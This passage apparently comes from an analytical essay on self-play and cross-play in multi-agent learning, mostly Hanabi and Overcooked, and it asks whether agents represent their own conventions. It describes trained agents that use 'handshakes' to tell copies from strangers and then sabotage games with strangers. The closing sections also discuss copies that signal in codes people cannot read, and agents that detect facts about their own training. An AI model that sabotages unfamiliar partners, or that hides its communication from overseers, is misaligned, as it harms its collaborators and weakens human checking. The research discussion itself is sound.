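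In another experiment, the agents could observe only their own square and what they were carrying, while their partners ranged from reliable to almost completely random. Recurrent agents trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. The agents trained with varied partners must have learned to adapt to an unseen partner from the effects of its work.

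### A partner that never changes

Ordinary self-play resembles training with a single partner. The partner changes as the network learns, but slowly, and at any stage of training every game is with the same one. The network's weights can therefore come to produce the responses that suit that partner, and the network doesn't need a state that records which partner it has.

The cat/dog game shows the difference. Suppose Alice and Bob play two rounds, Alice always signals, and Bob sees the pet at the end of each round. If every Alice uses the same code, Bob can score 20 points by reading the signal the same way each time, without remembering anything about his partner.

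Now suppose that half of the Alices use the opposite code. In the first round, Bob should bail out for 1 point and notice which signal went with which animal. In the second, he can use that code to score 10, for a total of 11. If he couldn't remember the first round, he should bail out twice and score 2. Bob therefore gains 9 points from a memory that differs according to Alice's code, but he would gain nothing from it if the Alices were identical.

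Some variants of self-play give an agent a reason to identify its partner. In other-play, the copy's labels change from game to game, and a recurrent network could in principle infer some of them during a long game. Any-Play encourages identification more directly, by giving the team a bonus when the second agent identifies the first agent's style. Plain self-play has no comparable incentive. A high score with a copy therefore isn't evidence that an agent has an internal model of its partner, though it may still have one, because a network can learn more than its task requires.

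Researchers can also build agents that keep their knowledge of the game separate from their knowledge of each partner. The agents in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) use one part of the network for the rules of a task and a separate part for each partner's conventions. This helps an agent adapt quickly to a new partner and lets it reuse what it learned about an old partner in a new task. Plain self-play agents have no such division, and training with only one partner does not encourage one. Such an agent's knowledge of Hanabi and of its copy's hints may be mixed throughout the same weights.

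### Handshakes

Agents can also learn to test whether a partner is one of their own kind. This happens when researchers try to produce a varied set of training partners by rewarding each new agent for playing badly with the existing ones. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, describe the basic objective as

$$\text{maximize}\quad J(\pi_n, \pi_n) - \alpha\, J(\pi_n, \pi^*)$$

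where $\pi_n$ is the new agent, $\pi^*$ is the existing agent it plays best with, and $\alpha$ sets how much the second term counts. The idea is that an agent that plays well with its copy and badly with the others must have a different convention.

But an agent can also satisfy this objective by recognizing when its partner isn't a copy and then sabotaging the game. In one example, a cook in Overcooked begins by putting a plate in a strange place. A copy would pick it up, whereas another agent keeps fetching onions. If the plate is still there later, the first cook sabotages the game. Sarkar and colleagues call such an opening a handshake. Two agents may cook almost identically after the handshake and still have a very low cross-play score.

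Handshakes barely lower an agent's self-play score. Its copy always responds correctly, so handshakes never fail in self-play, and what the agent would do after a failure doesn't affect that score. When a handshake does fail, the second term of the objective rewards the agent for doing as much damage as possible.

Sarkar and colleagues' solution, called mixed-play, makes a failed handshake less informative. The program starts a game with moves drawn at random from self-play and cross-play, then switches without warning at a random moment to self-play, where the agent earns the normal reward. So even after nobody picks up a plate, the agent may still need to try to win the rest of the game.

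They tested this in a game where two players move along a line of five positions and score by landing on the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty, so sabotage is easy to detect.

| Weight given to mixed-play | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play games in which a player stepped off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% |
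| 0.50 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% |
| 1.00 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% |

With a weight of 0.5, the new agent played perfectly with its copy and never stepped off the line with the other agent, but the two still coordinated poorly, as we would expect if their conventions really differed. Without mixed-play, self-play also suffered, which Sarkar and colleagues attribute to the moves the agents used for handshakes. With a weight of 1, the new agent followed the old convention in 24% of cross-play games.

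*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023), by Cui, Lupu and colleagues, deals with the same problem. As Sarkar and colleagues describe it, agents trained to be incompatible learned to end games quickly by playing cards they knew would fail. The solution, which resembles off-belief learning, replaces the real game with a fictitious one that fits everything the agent has observed, so the agent can no longer tell from its observations whether it is in self-play or cross-play. This requires hidden information, which the original Overcooked doesn't have.

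Mixed-play doesn't always prevent sabotage in Overcooked either. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that in cross-play, agents trained with Sarkar and colleagues' method stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish.

An agent that uses a handshake tests its partner and behaves differently depending on the result, which is closer to recognizing its own kind than ordinary cross-play failure is. An ordinary self-play agent may treat every partner the same way and fail with some because its conventions don't suit them. The objective that produces handshakes rewards an agent for telling copies of itself from other partners, but the self-play objective does not.

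Even so, a handshake tests only one response, so a stranger who happened to pick up the plate would pass. The agent may not need an internal record of the result, since the plate's position shows whether the partner responded. In Hanabi, the hints and discards could provide the same information.

### Private codes between different networks

Handshakes depend on the difference between copies and strangers, but private codes don't require copies. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, trained pairs of one aerial observer and one ground vehicle. The observer can see which of four sectors contains a goal, and the vehicle has to drive there without seeing the goal. At each decision, the observer can send one of four symbols that have no preset meaning. The observer and vehicle have different bodies and jobs, so neither plays with a copy of itself.

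Chauhan and Bera trained 25 observer-vehicle pairs from different seeds and tested every observer with every vehicle. Vehicles reached the goal in 98.0% of games with their own observer but only 14.4% with an observer from another run. A hand-written controller that received no messages succeeded 24.2% of the time, so messages from another run's observer seem to be worse than none. The Hanabi experiments show the same pattern, although those agents did train with copies of themselves.

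The codes also differ by more than the names of the symbols. If every observer had one symbol for each sector, renaming the symbols would make any two runs compatible. The best renaming that Chauhan and Bera found closed only about 17% of the gap between the two success rates, and a deliberately scrambled version closed almost 9%. One reason may be that the symbols encode both the goal's sector and the direction the vehicle should steer. If one vehicle treats a symbol as a place and another treats it as a turn, no renaming will translate between them. Some of the failures could also come from vehicles reaching unfamiliar positions, which the experiment did not control for.

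However, the observers' messages differ between runs even when no vehicle has to act on them. Chauhan and Bera trained a classifier to identify the goal's sector from one run's symbols. It was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for always guessing the most common sector. On other runs, it was right 27.1% of the time, or 41.6% after the symbols were renamed.

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports a similar result for a task in which agents must tell each other about their own states. The messages mainly carry information about the sender, but the symbol for each state varies between training runs. An agent can therefore send messages about itself in a code it has no separate record of.

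*Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019) separates knowledge of a partner's code from knowledge of one's own. Two networks have to choose the better of two tools for a piece of fruit. One sees the fruit and the other sees the tools. They take turns sending one of ten symbols until one of them chooses a tool. The networks have the same architecture but separate weights, and they swap roles at random, so each learns to talk about both fruit and tools.

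The two networks chose the better tool about 97% of the time when paired with each other. When Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the second network with a copy of the first, success fell to 67%, and to 65% with kinds of fruit the networks hadn't trained on. Both rates were lower than those of networks trained without any messages, which still chose the better tool 84% to 89% of the time because some tools are better for most fruit.

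The two networks seem to have used different codes for the same things. Bouchacourt and Baroni trained a classifier to identify the objects from conversations in which the first network had the fruit and the second had the tools. When the networks swapped roles, the classifier did no better than guessing from how common each object was. Success was still above the 50% expected by chance, apparently because the networks had learned which tools are generally useful, not because their codes partly overlapped.

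As in the earlier example of two Hanabi networks, each network had learned to read its partner's code while sending messages in a different one. An ordinary self-play agent can read its own signals because it trained with a partner that used them, so its success with a copy doesn't show that it treats the code as its own.

Bouchacourt and Baroni suggest that agents might develop a common code if they also received their own messages as input, or if they were trained in larger groups. For the second idea, they cite an earlier experiment by Graesser and colleagues with a simpler signalling game, in which a common language emerged only in communities larger than a single pair.

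## Whether knowledge of one's own conventions is self-representation

A self-play agent reads its copy's hints correctly and misreads the hints of a stranger that plays just as well. This might suggest that the agent knows something about itself. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The agent scores highly with copies of itself.
2. It scores badly with equally skilled agents from other training runs.
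3. What it has with copies and lacks with strangers is knowledge of the partner's code.
4. When the partner is a copy, that code is the agent's own policy for giving hints.
5. So the agent has knowledge of its own policy, and in that sense of itself.

The cross-play scores support the first two steps, at least for agents like the twelve SAD agents in Hanabi. The other steps depend on what "knowledge" means, and there are at least four possibilities, from the least to the most demanding:

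| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fit | The agent's responses suit the signals of a copy. |
| Tacit encoding | Training has shaped the responses around the policy's signals, so they contain information about the policy, but no separate state stands for it. |
| Weak self-representation | An internal state carries information about the policy, and the agent uses the state for that information. |
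| Strong self-representation | The agent also represents the policy as its own. |

The fit between an agent's signals and its responses could be accidental. If a network's weights were set at random and happened to match those of a trained Hanabi agent, the network would play just as well with its copies, but the policy's signals would have had no role in shaping its responses. Self-play agents clearly have more than accidental fit, because training adjusted how they read hints to how their partner gave them. The disagreement is about the other three grades.

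### The chess program and its queen

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) discusses a remark that the philosopher Daniel Dennett heard from the designer of a chess program, who said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, since an opponent could usually chase the queen around the board. But Dennett noted that the program contained nothing like the sentence "I should get my queen out early".

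Cummins describes several ways a system can have information that it doesn't represent. The simplest is to execute a rule. Cummins argues that a chess program with the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" represents this rule only in the degenerate sense in which a rubber band represents "if pulled, then stretch". The program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it stores them and uses them as premises to work out a move. For Cummins, a state can count as knowledge or belief only if the system can reason from it and evidence can change it.

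The computer may have the program's instructions in a file on its disk. Cummins replies that the software running the program reads that file, but the chess player doesn't. Similarly, a neural network's weights determine everything a Hanabi agent does, and a researcher can copy or inspect them, but the agent doesn't consult them as a description of its policy.

Information can also depend on the surroundings. Cummins imagines giving someone directions from their house to his, using only left and right turns and counts of intersections and houses. If the directions are correct, they carry the information that he lives at a certain place. But nobody could work out the address without following the directions or tracing them on a map. If they also had directions to the house of someone called Paul, they couldn't even tell from the directions whether Paul and Cummins live at the same address.

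A rule such as "after a red hint, play your newest card" works in a similar way. It doesn't specify who gives red hints or why. Following it leads to a playable card when the partner is a copy of the agent, but may lose a life when the partner is a stranger, just as Cummins's directions would lead to the wrong house from a different starting point. We would expect cross-play failure if the information were partly in the agent's responses and partly in the partner they suit. In that case it would be misleading to say that the agent alone knows the code.

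### Knowing what to do and knowing why

The third step of the argument is that agents score higher in self-play than in cross-play because they know the code. Unfamiliar positions probably cause some of the lost points, but the SAD agents' responses to hints show that their codes do differ. It is harder to establish what an agent knows when it can read a code.

Cummins illustrates this with a broken appliance. An expert follows the rule "if it doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in". A novice believes that an unplugged appliance won't start, and has to infer from this that the plug is worth checking. Cummins thinks the two know different things, though people often describe them as having the same knowledge in different forms. Because the novice has to figure out what the expert already knows to do, they should differ in their speed and in the mistakes they make.

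A Hanabi agent might have learned only to play its newest card after a red hint. Or it might have a state that amounts to "my partner gives a red hint when my newest card is playable", from which it could draw other conclusions. For example, if the partner has a spare hint token and nothing better to do, but gives no red hint, the newest card probably isn't playable. Success in self-play doesn't show which kind of agent it is, because a network could learn each of these responses separately.

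Level-1 off-belief agents don't draw such a conclusion, even though they tend to hint at playable cards themselves. Off-belief learning is designed to prevent such inferences, so ordinary self-play agents may well make them.

### The shopper with the torn sack

The last step of the argument moves from knowledge of a code to knowledge of oneself, because the code is the agent's own. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes a case where a similar step fails. He followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him that he was making a mess. The trail got thicker each time Perry went around the counter, and he eventually realized that he was the shopper.

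Perry believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was right, but that shopper was Perry himself. He only stopped and rearranged the sack when he came to believe "I am making a mess". If we replace "I" with another description of him, the belief no longer explains why he stopped. If he had believed that the only bearded philosopher in the shop was making a mess, he would have checked his own cart only if he also believed that he was that philosopher. The same is true of his name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* points out that if he had forgotten who he was, he could have chased John Perry around the supermarket. Ball's *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts* mentions a version in which Perry sees his reflection and thinks "he is making a mess" without recognizing himself.

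Similarly, a Hanabi agent might have information about a policy that is in fact its own. If so, the fourth step is true, and the conclusion holds in the same sense that Perry knew something about himself while he was still chasing the shopper. But it doesn't follow that the agent represents the policy as its own.

This doesn't mean that an agent needs a word like "I". Ruth Millikan argues in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) that indexicals, words such as "I" and "now" whose reference depends on who uses them and when, don't have the special role in guiding action that others had given them. Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, develop this idea with JP-B4, an imaginary robot that is leaking oil. Suppose its program responds to a fault by finding the robot named in the fault report, grabbing it and towing it to the repair shop. If the report is "I am leaking oil",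 JP-B4 will look for a robot called "I" and fail to find one. But if a special rule makes JP-B4 drive to the shop whenever the report names "JP-B4", that name plays the same role for the robot that "I" plays for Perry.

Anderson and Perlis therefore define self-representation by what a token does. "JP-B4" is a self-representation for the robot if three conditions hold:

- The robot uses the token to represent something.
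- The token represents that robot.
- Whenever the robot acts on something under the description "JP-B4", it acts on itself.

The description "the only bearded philosopher in the market" meets the first two conditions for Perry but not the third, since deciding to stop that philosopher wouldn't make Perry stop. The third condition is a usable test for strong self-representation because it depends on what a system does, not on whether it is conscious.

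Anderson and Perlis also explain that a system needs such a token to register whether information is about itself or about something else, if it has to respond to the same information differently in the two cases. A Hanabi agent has to make this distinction because it should play a playable card in its own hand but hint at one in its partner's. The game makes the distinction easy by supplying the two hands in different parts of the input, much as sensors in JP-B4's joints report only on JP-B4's limbs.

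In ordinary self-play, both players always have the same policy, so an agent never has to respond differently depending on whose policy a fact concerns. A marker for its own policy would earn it no points. Training that mixes copies with other partners can make such a marker useful, as it does for agents that learn handshakes. Ordinary self-play rewards an agent for fitting its own conventions, but not for representing them as its own.

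In a later essay, "Thought without Representation" (1986), Perry imagines the people of Z-land, who never leave and have no contact with anywhere else. When one of them says "it is raining", the others close their windows and fetch umbrellas. Their belief is about the weather in Z-land, but they don't need an idea of Z-land, because the weather they talk about is always the weather there. A self-play agent is in the same position with its partner's policy. Its reading of a hint is correct or incorrect relative to that policy, but the network doesn't need to represent the policy.

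### When a state represents something

Weak self-representation requires an internal state that carries information about the policy and that the agent uses for that information. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives a general account of when a state inside a system represents something. It starts from a task function, a result that the system produces reliably in varying conditions and that a process such as evolution or learning has stabilized. As Egan summarizes the account, an internal state represents a feature of the environment if two further conditions hold:

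- The state correlates with a feature that matters for the task, or has a structure that corresponds to it.
- The system processes the state according to an algorithm, and this processing is crucial to performing the task.

Scoring points is the obvious task function for a Hanabi agent, since training stabilized the behaviour that earns them. Suppose a red hint changes the network's hidden state in a way that correlates with the newest card being playable, and the network uses this change to choose its move. The state then plausibly represents the card rather than the sender's policy, which only explains why the state correlates with the card.

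No state that changes during play could correlate with the copy's policy, because the policy is the same in every game. The weights do vary with the policy across training runs, so a researcher who compares runs could learn something about the policy from the weights. But nothing in an agent's own network takes the weights as input.

The second kind of relation, a corresponding structure, is more promising. In the cat/dog game, Bob's responses to "on" and "off" correspond exactly to Alice's code. But each time he plays, he uses only his response to the signal he sees. On Shea's account, the pair of responses represents Alice's code only if some process uses the correspondence, for example to work out what Alice would have signalled if the pet had been a dog. A network could contain such a process, but the game doesn't require one.

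The Bayesian Action Decoder is a clearer case. Its program rules out hands using a plan that changes from turn to turn, and the calculation depends on that plan, so the plan meets both conditions. When both players are copies, the plan comes from the policy they share, which makes it a weak self-representation but not a strong one, because the calculation would be the same if the plan belonged to any other agent.

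Egan objects that Shea's account has an unrecognized pragmatic element and that it gives the content of representations no explanatory role. Shea has replied to both objections. If content does depend partly on what researchers want to explain, there may be no sharp boundary between tacit encoding and weak self-representation. Researchers could still agree on what happens when they change a particular state, and the experiments below are about such changes.

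### Information about the sender

The argument for self-knowledge is most convincing when it starts from Bayes' rule rather than the scores. A receiver needs information about the sender's policy to infer more from a hint than its literal content. Self-play agents make such inferences consistently over thousands of games, so they must have that information in some form. Since the sender and receiver share a policy in self-play, this is also information about the receiver's own policy.

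The network reads hints in a way that matches how it gives them because its reading depended on its giving during training. If it had drifted towards giving hints in a different code, it would have learned to read that code too. The agent therefore has information about its own policy because of how that policy developed. A sceptic who accepts only that the two match can't easily explain this dependence, and I take it to be enough for tacit encoding.

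We might stop there, as we do with a lock. A lock opens for its key because a locksmith matched the two, and the locksmith would have set the pins differently for a different key. The lock contains information about the key, since someone could measure the pins and make a new key, but we don't need to suppose that the lock represents the key to explain why it opens.

The word "self" also comes from the experimenter, who knows that the same weights control both players. The agent receives only the state of the game and its partner's moves. If a researcher replaced the agent's copy with a hand-written table that made the same moves in the same situations, the agent would receive the same inputs and play exactly as before, with the same success, even though the table isn't the agent. Conversely, Bouchacourt and Baroni's networks failed when paired with their own copies because they had learned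 to read a different sender.

Unlike a lock, which has one response to its key, a Hanabi agent combines a hint with the state of the stacks and earlier hints, and it can use what it learns a turn later. But what it learns could be a fact about the card, such as "this one is probably playable", so comparing the agent to a lock understates what it knows about the game more than what it knows about itself.

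### Experiments that would separate the grades

Cross-play scores are the same whichever grade an agent has reached, so researchers would need other tests to tell the grades apart. The cat/dog game is simple enough to show what researchers could look for.

Suppose a network plays both Alice, the sender, and Bob, the receiver, and uses "on" for a cat. Researchers could retrain it as Alice until it uses "off" for a cat, without letting it practise as Bob. They could then test it as Bob, first with the original Alice and then with the retrained one. If the network stores its way of reading signals separately, it should still read "on" as a cat. If it reads signals by working out what it would have sent, its reading should reverse along with its sending.

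| How the network reads signals | Score with the original Alice | Score with the retrained Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Stored responses | 10 | −10 |
| By consulting its own way of sending | −10 | 10 |

Tacit encoding predicts the result in the first row, and weak self-representation predicts the result in the second. Retraining Alice might also damage Bob's responses by accident, because both roles use the same weights. Researchers would need a control in which they retrain Alice by a similar amount on something unrelated to the code. Even a clean reversal would leave some doubt, because the network might use one shared dictionary for sending and reading without any information about who uses it. The same test would work in Hanabi, where researchers could retrain how an agent gives hints and measure whether its responses to hints change.

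The experiments by Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a way to look for a state that stands for a code. In a two-round cat/dog version, Alice's code would serve as the partner's hidden trait. Researchers would save Bob's hidden state after a first round with each kind of Alice, swap the two states, and show him the same signal in the second round.

If Bob uses a memory of the code, he should read the signal according to the transplanted state, but the swap should make no difference if he has only stored responses. An agent trained with both kinds of Alice should pass this test, because its score depends on remembering. An ordinary self-play agent should fail, since it has always had the same partner. If it passed, that would be surprising evidence that self-play had produced a separate state for the code, and would count strongly against the comparison with a lock.

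*Self-Awareness*, drafted at OpenAI in 2022 as a proposal for testing language models, suggests comparing how well two similar models predict themselves and each other. In a hypothetical example, BigBot correctly predicts 95% of the time whether its own answers will be right, but only 90% of the time for OmegaStar's answers. OmegaStar is 90% accurate for both models. Because the two were trained on nearly the same data, BigBot seems to have some direct access to what it knows.

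With Hanabi agents, researchers could add a small output to each of two networks and train it to predict what either agent would do in a hypothetical position. If the agents have weak self-representation, each network should learn to predict itself faster than it learns to predict the other. But tacit encoding might produce the same result. Each network already computes its own moves, so the new output could copy them if the network can take the hypothetical position as ordinary input. A better test would be to have the network predict what its agent would do in the partner's seat while the agent is playing from its own.

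Results from language models show how hard such comparisons are to interpret. *Self-Awareness* cites an experiment in which researchers trained each of two models with the same architecture to predict which questions it and the other could answer. Predictions about one model seemed to be better when that model was the one trained to make them, but for the other model this made little difference. *Self-Awareness* treats the result as a reason to doubt the method, because it considers it so implausible that only one of the two had learned to introspect.

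Strong self-representation requires the agent to apply information about a policy to its own behaviour. Suppose several numbered policies play the cat/dog game, and an agent learns what each one's signals mean by playing as Bob. The agent itself is number 4, but nobody tells it so. Some games start with a notice that a certain policy will lose 20 points if it signals "on", and the agent learns that partners with that policy's number then avoid this signal.

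The agent then plays Alice and receives a notice about policy 4. If it represents policy 4 as just one policy among several, it will expect partners with that number to avoid "on" but will keep using the signal. If it represents policy 4 as its own, it should stop using the signal too. This is Anderson and Perlis's third condition in another form, and it resembles the test for what *Self-Awareness* calls self-location. The agent must not receive such notices as Alice during training, because it could then learn a simple rule about the number 4.

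Most small agents would probably fail the test, because their training doesn't reward them for discovering which number is theirs. Ordinary self-play agents couldn't take it, since they have no names for policies and no way to receive facts about them. No published cross-play results come close to testing this grade.

### Systems without models of people or of themselves

The differences between these grades matter for proposals to limit what an AI system knows. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant recommend more work on safe AI systems that don't model people, partly because people can check such systems' work more reliably. If a system with no model of human judgement designs a city's transport network and people find the design convincing, it probably looks good because it is good, whereas a system with such a model may have found a design that only looks good to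 people. Kumar and Garrabrant also think that a system with an accurate model of people is only a small change away from one that manipulates them, so programming errors would be more dangerous.

Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in a procedurally generated virtual world is much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Hanabi self-play is a small example of the first kind of training, since the agents learn without seeing people play. Some information about people still gets in, because people designed Hanabi and, as Kumar and Garrabrant note, even abstract puzzles reveal something about their designers. They also acknowledge that it is hard to specify useful tasks without modelling people, and they don't regard their arguments as decisive.

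Their proposal is about models of people, but a designer might also want a system to have no model of itself. It would be hopeless to demand that such a system contain no information about its own policy, because any network's weights determine its policy. A workable requirement would have to exclude states that the system can use as information about itself. By that standard, the training methods differ in what they leave behind:

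| Training method | Information about policies that the agent is likely to keep |
|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | Its own code, including arbitrary choices |
| Self-play with high entropy | Its own code, which agents from other runs share |
| Other-play | Its own habits that don't depend on arbitrary labels |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | How it will play in future, but not what its past hints imply |
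| Off-belief learning, higher levels | The code of the level below, which may be close to its own |
| Training with varied partners | A memory of the current partner's traits, where this helps |

Tacit encoding is enough to explain what the agent does in all but the last row. Training with varied partners is the clearest way to produce an agent that models others, and if the partners are people, it will probably model people. A designer who wants good teamwork with people but no model of them therefore has a difficult choice. Off-belief learning is a partial solution, since it uses no human data but still improves play with an agent that imitates people. Ordinary self-play is a worse choice because several copies could exchange messages in a code that people can't read, which would make their work harder to check even if none of them modelled human judgement.

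An agent can also tacitly encode a code without knowing that it is an AI or that someone trained it. When Bob reads "on" as a cat, his response would be equally correct whether the sender was a person, a hand-written program or another network, as long as the sender used the same code. The score doesn't depend on what kind of thing the sender is, so learning this earns the agent no extra reward.

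*Self-Awareness* distinguishes self-knowledge, introspection and self-location. Self-knowledge includes facts such as being a neural network and having a certain training set-up. Introspection is direct access to some of one's own states, and self-location is applying what one knows about a particular system to one's own predictions and actions. An imaginary language model called OracleBot has read a great deal about OracleBot and can predict its own inner workings, but it does not apply this knowledge to its own predictions and actions. Another imaginary model, GamerFriend, learns to play video games and chat with the other players. It introspects and locates itself correctly but has little self-knowledge. A Hanabi agent that has never read anything has even fewer ways than GamerFriend to find out what it is.

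Training can reward an agent for detecting facts about its own training, as it does with handshakes, although an agent can learn a handshake without any concept of training. A designer who wants a system to remain unaware of its training would have to check what the rewards depend on as well as what the training data contain.
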